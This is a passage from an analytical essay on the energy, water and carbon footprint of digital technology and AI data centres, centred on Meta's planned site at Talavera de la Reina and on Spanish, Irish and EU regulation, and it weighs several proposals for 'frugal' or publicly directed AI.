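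Several other things hid that problem. Technology companies published reports promising large savings in other sectors, and the conservation group WWF issued a joint manifesto with their sustainability association. France did not have to build power stations for its digital equipment, because more efficient household appliances freed up the electricity. Phones also look harmless because the 1.5 billion sold each year weigh only about 300,000 tonnes, but people use them to order clothes, food and transport. For Flipo, digital technology is therefore more like the shipping container than the printing press, and its own electricity use is only part of its effect.

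### Efficiency, clean power and savings elsewhere

The best argument against Flipo's projections comes from the data centres of the 2010s. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that data centres' energy use rose by only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, while their computing output grew more than sixfold. Flipo cites this paper in a passage on cooling and the reuse of heat but leaves out that result. Koomey wrote in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (2016) that many devices spend most of their time idle or asleep, and that their efficiency had improved faster in typical use than at full output.

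Since then, demand has grown faster than efficiency. The European Commission (2025), citing the International Energy Agency, estimates that data centres use 415 TWh of electricity a year worldwide. Their use has grown by 12% a year over five years, and AI is expected to drive much of the next increase. The Shift Project's *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs* (2026) estimates that they used 165 TWh in 2014 and 420 TWh in 2024, and finds no plateau. This growth of almost 10% a year means Flipo's growth rate fits data centres better than the sector as a whole. Data centres are still a small source of emissions, producing 0.5% of global CO<sub>2</sub> according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*.

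Clean electricity could weaken the link between computing and emissions. In *Rapport Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages* (2026), a French working group set up at the government's initiative argued that France needs more data centres of its own, because more than half of the electricity for French digital use is consumed abroad, on grids that emit far more carbon. That share is plausible only for data centres, since ADEME estimates that foreign data centres account for 13.5 of the 65 TWh used by French digital services, or 21%. Moving that computing to France would still cut emissions, but it would do little about manufacturing, which causes 60% of the French digital carbon footprint and mostly happens elsewhere. The data centres would also need low-carbon power that cars and heating will require.

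The remaining argument is that digital tools save more in other sectors than they use. In a study for the French government, ADEME (2025) assessed the net effect of five applications in energy, transport, cities and farming. The results were fairly positive, though the agency warned of possible rebound effects and advised restraint in digitalisation. The study is better evidence than the industry's promises because it subtracts the tools' own impact. But five cases are too few to establish a net saving for the whole sector, which also includes streaming, games and advertising.

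Flipo objects more fundamentally that the gains companies promise are mainly in productivity, which will help the sectors concerned grow and will not necessarily shrink their footprint. This argument is the closest the report comes to GEF's post-growth publications. It is a reason to measure a sector's total emissions as well as its emissions per product, but it does not show that every saving disappears. A heating control that cuts a building's gas use still saves gas if the owner spends the money saved on something less polluting.

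### What sufficiency would mean in practice

In an earlier article, *L'enjeu de la sobriété numérique*, Flipo (2022) distinguishes sufficiency, which concerns how people live, from "green IT", which makes equipment cleaner, and "IT for green", which uses digital technology to clean up other sectors.

The Shift Project's version is mild. In its "sobriety" scenario, people choose video more selectively and keep smartphones slightly longer. Mobile traffic still grows by 25% a year, and manufacturers sell as many smartphones in 2025 as in 2017, but energy use rises by only about 1.5% a year after 2020. In 2025 it is about a third lower than in the comparable scenario without these changes.

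In the most restrained of ADEME's long-term scenarios for France (ADEME, 2024), digital emissions halve from their 2020 level and electricity use falls by more than 75%, to 12 TWh. In the least restrained, emissions grow fivefold and electricity use reaches 137 TWh, partly because of connected objects and data centres. Arcep (2023) expects emissions to triple by 2050 if current trends continue. ADEME's scenarios differ so widely because they assume different ways of life, which makes them more useful for comparing political choices than for predicting demand.

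Different people would make those choices. An employer can keep laptops for longer, and EU product rules can make phones easier to repair. *La sobriété numérique* (2024) explains that French law required municipalities with more than 50,000 inhabitants to adopt a responsible digital strategy by January 2025. Limits on streaming or gaming would affect far more people and would need a decision by a parliament. They would also need to take account of differences in device ownership. Cisco, the network equipment maker, expected North Americans to have an average of 12.9 connected devices each by 2021, compared with 1.4 for people in the Middle East and Africa, so a uniform cut would be hard to defend.

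Some uses are easier to give up than others. According to Flipo, a double-sided digital billboard consumes about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, more than two French households, and few residents would lose anything they need if their town refused one. Cloud gaming is a harder case. A 10-watt device at home can cause up to 520 watts of consumption in data centres, but playing the same game on a powerful home computer also uses a lot of electricity. Flipo would rather do without many surveillance cameras, but shopkeepers and police forces might well call them essential, and a council would have to consider more than their energy use.

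## Data centres and AI: water, energy and proposals for regulation, 2024 to 2026

Local and regional governments also have to decide whether to accept data centres. In April 2024 the journalist Pablo Jiménez Arandia reported on one such decision in the Green European Journal's *Dry Land for Thirsty Data*. Meta confirmed in 2022 that it would spend €1.1 billion on a data centre in Talavera de la Reina, a city of about 84,000 people in the dry centre of Spain. The regional government of Castilla-La Mancha declared it a Project of Singular Interest, a legal status that eases approval and makes a project difficult to challenge.

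Jiménez Arandia gives the area of the site as 191,000 hectares, which is three times the size of the city of Madrid and almost certainly an error. Revolve's *The Data Centre Dilemma* gives 191 hectares.

### Why the site needs water

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. In many large data centres, pipes of chilled water carry the heat out of the server rooms in a closed loop, which loses little water. Most of the water is lost outside, where the loop releases its heat. A dry cooler blows air across the pipes, which works less well on hot days. An evaporative system adds water, and each litre that evaporates removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. The engineering firm Arup notes that water makes the outdoor equipment more efficient in certain weather. Without water, an operator usually needs more electricity for fans and chillers in that weather.

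Meta's first plan for Talavera required 665.4 million litres of drinking water a year. InSpain.news, citing the project's technical report, puts the installed electrical capacity at 248 megawatts. At full load all year, the site would use about 2.2 TWh, just under 1% of Spain's electricity. Evaporating all the water would remove only about a fifth of the heat produced by that electricity use, so the first design probably relied on water mainly in hot weather.

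Meta's site could draw up to 195 litres of water a second at peak flow, according to a Bloomberg caption in Getty Images' *Thirsty Data Centers Are Making Hot Summers Even Scarier* (2023). The yearly average is 21 litres a second. At the peak rate, the site would use a year's water in about 40 days, so the annual total is a poor guide to the strain on the supply.

### The argument in Talavera

In 2023, two months after the region published its first technical assessment, the public authority that manages the Tagus river basin warned about the project's water use. Jiménez Arandia writes that the demand would leave very little water for anything else, which looks exaggerated. People in Spain each use about 128 litres a day at home, so the project's 665.4 million litres would supply about 14,000 people for a year, or a sixth of Talavera's population. The project would place a heavy new demand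 on the city's drinking water, but it would not use nearly all of it.

Meta then presented a plan that used 24% less water, partly by using dry coolers. This would have cut consumption to about 506 million litres, close to the 504 million that Revolve reports. In its environmental assessment of March 2024, the regional government called the expected consumption "adequate" for the area.

Miguel Ángel Hernández of the campaign group Ecologistas en Acción objected that the calculations assumed an average mix of wet and dry years, while the Tagus basin is getting drier. The experience of Luis Miguel Pinero, who grows organic vegetables with water from the Alberche, supports this objection. Meta would use the same river, and recent water restrictions have mostly come in late August and September. When the Alberche ran low, farmers received water from the more polluted Tagus, which Pinero cannot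 use. A data centre that needs most of its water in hot weather would compete with farms when water is already short.

Pinero nevertheless saw practically no public opposition. Unemployment in the area was 24%, and people hoped for jobs. The activist Aurora Gómez, who founded the campaign Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("Your cloud dries my river"), believes companies choose ageing, depopulated areas for this reason. When Gómez was a teenager, the same region took farmland that Gómez's grandfather worked and built an airport on it, also as a Project of Singular Interest, but no planes take off from there today. Meta is paying for the data centre, so a failure would cost the public less money, but the region would still have committed land and grid connections to it.

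Meta planned to build the largest data centre in the Netherlands on farmland in Zeewolde, a small Dutch town. It had already been negotiating with the local authorities for months when Susan Schaap, a resident, first heard of the plan on a video call with about 50 councillors and neighbours. The data centre's demand for electricity turned most residents against it, and Schaap led the campaign that stopped the project, which Meta cancelled in 2022. National politics helped the campaign, since the Dutch Senate had asked the government to delay the project and Meta needed some state-owned land.

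Jiménez Arandia argues that such resistance is sending technology companies to southern Europe, where governments are keener on foreign investment. A former Meta engineer told the journalist that finding "receptive" areas was what mattered most. However, Meta was pursuing Talavera and Zeewolde at the same time, so Talavera was not simply a replacement.

### Talavera since 2024

Meta has changed its plan again. *Meta está a punto de levantar en Talavera un gigante tecnológico* (Fdez, August 2026) reports expected water consumption of 200 million litres a year with dry-air cooling. The article describes this as six times less than the first estimate, but it is 3.3 times less than 665.4 million litres. It also reports 250 permanent jobs, or up to 780 jobs a year including the supply chain. With an investment of at least €1 billion, that is about €4 million for each permanent job, so Talavera's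 hopes for jobs depend largely on suppliers and on other companies following Meta.

The region finished reorganising the plots in August, which allowed Meta to apply for building licences (Europa Press, *Meta ya puede solicitar licencias de obra al Ayuntamiento*, 2026). Meta's developer lodged a planning guarantee on 2 September (Cuadernos Manchegos, *Meta avanza en Talavera con un campus tecnológico de 750 millones*, 2026). By early December, seven years after the project was first proposed, the region had begun to expropriate rural land for the site's power supply and access roads (Bachiller, *Comienza el proceso de expropiaciones en Talavera de la Reina*, 2026).

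In August, Spain's national government proposed energy and environmental requirements for data centres above one megawatt, including some that had already applied for a grid connection, according to Cándido (2026) in *Spanish data centres face new demands*. The draft required them to cover at least 80% of their consumption with renewable power in every hour and to keep their data in the EU. Castilla-La Mancha objected that the efficiency and water criteria ignored the Spanish climate and endangered the Talavera project, as Bachiller (2026) reported in *Diez pegas de Castilla-La Mancha al decreto de centros de datos*. The 80% requirement went ahead in November, according to Euronews' *Spain requires data centres to draw 80% of their electricity from renewables* (2026).

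### Carbon in Ireland, water in Spain

There is a climate argument for moving data centres south. In an investigation that Jiménez Arandia co-reported for the Irish news site The Journal, Paul Deane, a clean energy lecturer at University College Cork, said that relocating data centres from Ireland would probably be better for the environment in most cases. Ireland's cool climate reduces the need for cooling, but gas supplied 44% of its electricity in 2023, while renewables supplied more than half of Spain's.

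Generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity that year emitted on average roughly 250 grams of CO<sub>2</sub> in Ireland and about 120 in Spain. A data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would therefore have caused about 220,000 tonnes a year in Ireland and 105,000 in Spain. The actual difference depends on which power stations meet the extra demand. On a sunny afternoon in Spain, solar farms that would otherwise have to switch off may meet it, but after dark gas plants are more likely to. An hourly renewable requirement deals with this better than an annual one, which an operator can meet by buying surplus solar power at midday.

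Ireland also had little spare grid capacity. Data centres used 18% of the country's electricity, compared with 5.2% in the Netherlands, the next highest share in the EU. The grid operator, EirGrid, had imposed a de facto moratorium on new connections, and some data centre operators responded by building their own gas-fired generators. In December 2025 the Irish regulator allowed new connections again, on condition that large data centres provide their own backup generation or storage and eventually match 80% of their yearly demand with new renewable power in Ireland.

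Deane's argument is about carbon and does not address water use. In Aragon, the north-eastern Spanish region where Amazon and Microsoft are expanding, towns had restricted water use after a long dry spell, and the data centres drew on the urban drinking supply. A government can reduce this conflict by requiring dry cooling, which uses somewhat more electricity, though the extra electricity does less harm on a cleaner grid.

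### Three proposals for AI

Since 2025 the Green European Journal has also published proposals for AI itself, starting in February 2025 with Florent Marcellesi's *Is a Green and Just AI Possible?*. Marcellesi, a former Green member of the European Parliament, wants "frugal AI", a term from the French standards association for systems used only when they bring a clear benefit that less energy-intensive tools can't. In *Beyond AI Futurism*, Schwope and Schröder (2025) are more concerned with who directs the technology. They criticise the belief that AI's advance is inevitable and will solve problems such as climate change, because this belief excuses present environmental damage by promising future benefits. In the interview *Toppling the AI Empire* (Giussani and Hao, July 2026), the American journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to empires that take data, labour and control of information.

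| Text | Would require | Would limit | Would build or fund publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcellesi | Openness about training data; a rating of each use by its ecological impact | Uses with an "unacceptable" impact, which low-tech tools would replace | A universal, open-source AI |
| Schwope and Schröder | Ecological costs in proportion to public value; open procurement and funding decisions | Market power, through competition law | Computing, open data and open models under democratic control |
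| Giussani and Hao | A say for workers, teachers, students and health staff | Use of current products, through boycotts by those who can abstain | Research with social goals; markets for alternative products |

Marcellesi's proposal is the only one of the three that would sort uses of AI by their environmental impact. It is modelled on the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI because they endanger people's rights and regulates others according to risk. Health care or education could still use high-impact AI, but it would be allocated according to public criteria. Minimal-impact AI would be freely available.

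AI's energy use depends less on the purpose of a request than on the model, the length of the answer and the number of users. A shopping list from a small model takes very little energy, whereas a medical research project might need thousands of chips for weeks. Banning such lists would save little energy unless people make an enormous number of them, though Marcellesi compares asking AI for one to driving a Ferrari to the bakery. Marcellesi also does not set thresholds for the categories.

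Schwope and Schröder's principle, which they take from the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, allows for an environmentally damaging project if its public benefit is large. Applying it means weighing carbon emissions against benefits such as better health care, and they acknowledge that methods for this still need developing. Their proposal on public money is easier to apply, because a government could attach environmental conditions to its funding of AI companies without first agreeing on a value for every use of AI. They cite research by Carsten Jung in Britain, which found that about one in five AI companies receives public funding but only one in seven focuses on solving a specific problem.

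Hao puts more faith in pressure from below, citing the fashion industry, where consumers, workers and regulators forced some improvement in supply chains. A boycott needs no new law, but people whose employers require AI can't easily join one. Boycotts also work better when buyers can compare products, and few AI companies publish enough information for that. In a review of Hao's book, Tibor Dessewffy shares the concern about AI's current direction but considers its future form far from certain (Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*). This uncertainty favours rules a government can revise over a permanent list of acceptable uses.

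All three texts call for European alternatives to Silicon Valley, but these would also need data centres. None specifies how much computing would be enough, which is the question that digital sufficiency raises.

### How large is AI's footprint?

Marcellesi is also the only one to give figures for individual users, which are of varying quality. Marcellesi says that ten queries to an early version of ChatGPT consumed 500 millilitres of water. The research behind this figure estimated 10 to 50 responses per 500 millilitres, so the essay uses the highest estimate of water per response. In August 2025 Google reported 0.26 millilitres for the median text request to its Gemini assistant, while the French company Mistral had earlier reported 45 millilitres for a page-long answer. Google counted the water used to cool its data centres but not to generate their electricity. Mistral's life-cycle analysis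 covered more of the supply chain.

The carbon figure is much less plausible. According to Marcellesi, a short conversation with ChatGPT emits 0.27 kilograms of CO<sub>2</sub>, or almost a tonne a year for ten conversations a day. Mistral reported 1.14 grams for a page-long answer, and Google 0.03 grams for a typical request. At Mistral's rate, ten answers a day would emit about 4 kilograms a year. A conversation may contain several answers, and an AI agent that works for hours uses far more energy than a chatbot, but neither explains a figure of 0.27 kilograms for a short chat. According to a note in the essay, AI data centres emit as much CO<sub>2</sub> as air traffic. Aviation causes about 2.5% of the world's CO<sub>2</sub> emissions, five times Carbon Brief's figure for all data centres.

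Marcellesi multiplies the water used per query by billions of queries and calls the result a rebound effect, though it is only a total. Such totals are still large. In December 2025 the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated that AI systems would cause between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> that year, roughly 0.1–0.2% of world emissions, and use 312 to 765 billion litres of water. Arup cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that all data centres use 560 billion litres a year, rising to 1,200 billion by 2030. AI cannot use more water than all data centres, so the top of de Vries-Gao's range must be counted differently, probably in how it treats the water used by power stations. The University of Groningen's *Does AI even fit within our planetary boundaries* gives a far larger figure, 9.3 trillion litres. It quotes the researcher Sun, who warns that renewable energy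 would shrink AI's carbon footprint but increase its use of land and water.

Better disclosure would narrow these ranges. Technology companies mostly publish totals for the whole business, without separating AI from email or video storage, and figures for a median request do not show how much the most demanding ones use. Amazon and Microsoft did not tell The Journal how much water their Spanish data centres use. According to Jiménez Arandia, journalists found in 2021 that a Microsoft site in the Netherlands was using four times as much water as the company had announced. Greenpeace's *Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* calls for companies to disclose the electricity used to run their AI. It also calls for new renewable capacity to cover AI's consumption, so that AI companies do not just buy clean power that others would have used.

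### What EU law requires

The EU already collects some of this information. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their electricity and water use, their share of renewable energy and how much waste heat they reuse. Operators first reported in September 2024 and now report every year. But the public sees mainly national and EU totals because the Commission keeps the data on individual sites confidential, so a resident of Talavera could not use the database to check whether Meta was keeping to 200 million litres of water.

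The Commission intends to use the reports for an EU-wide rating scheme, which would let customers compare data centres. A site could earn a better rating for efficient cooling, but a huge site and a small one could receive the same grade. The directive also requires data centres above one megawatt to reuse their waste heat where technically and economically feasible, but it does not limit a site's total consumption.

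The AI Act addresses energy mainly by requiring documentation. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document the known or estimated energy consumption of new models. They must give this information to the EU's AI Office on request but need not publish it, and many open-source models are exempt. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The Act also encourages voluntary codes on environmental sustainability and calls for technical standards to reduce energy use. It has no equivalent of Marcellesi's ecological categories, and its documentation rules do not cover water.

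The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. If every data centre matched the saving at Talavera and cut its water use per unit of capacity by 70%, tripling capacity would leave total water consumption only 10% lower than before. Electricity is harder to save. Data centres already use about 3% of Europe's supply, and if their consumption tripled along with their capacity, they would need the equivalent of about 9% of today's supply.

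### The case for building in Europe

Supporters of expansion argue that Europe depends too heavily on American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers about 15%. A foreign government could order its companies to hand over data or stop serving a European customer, such as a hospital or ministry with no other supplier. European start-ups and universities also need affordable computing to develop their own models, and the Commission worries that without it they will fall behind or move abroad. It plans public support for up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

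There is also an environmental argument for building data centres in the EU. Europeans will use AI wherever the servers are, and the EU can set conditions on water, power and waste heat only for data centres on its own territory. If they are not built there, the computing could move to a dirtier grid. This argument applies to computing that would happen anyway, but cheap new capacity would also encourage more use.

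In the Journal, Marcellesi wants Europe to develop its own technology as well as regulate other people's. Schwope and Schröder support strategic investment but object that the Action Plan puts competitiveness ahead of data protection, democratic accountability and social inclusion. Hao argues that Europe should treat sovereignty as a way to serve democracy and human rights rather than as a goal in itself.

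Meta's data centre project in Talavera would add to Europe's computing capacity, and Spanish and EU law would apply to the site, but Meta, an American company, would own the servers and decide what runs on them. A university that needs computing time gains little from a nearby data centre if Meta keeps all the capacity for itself. If governments want public money to buy independence, they will have to attach conditions on ownership and access.
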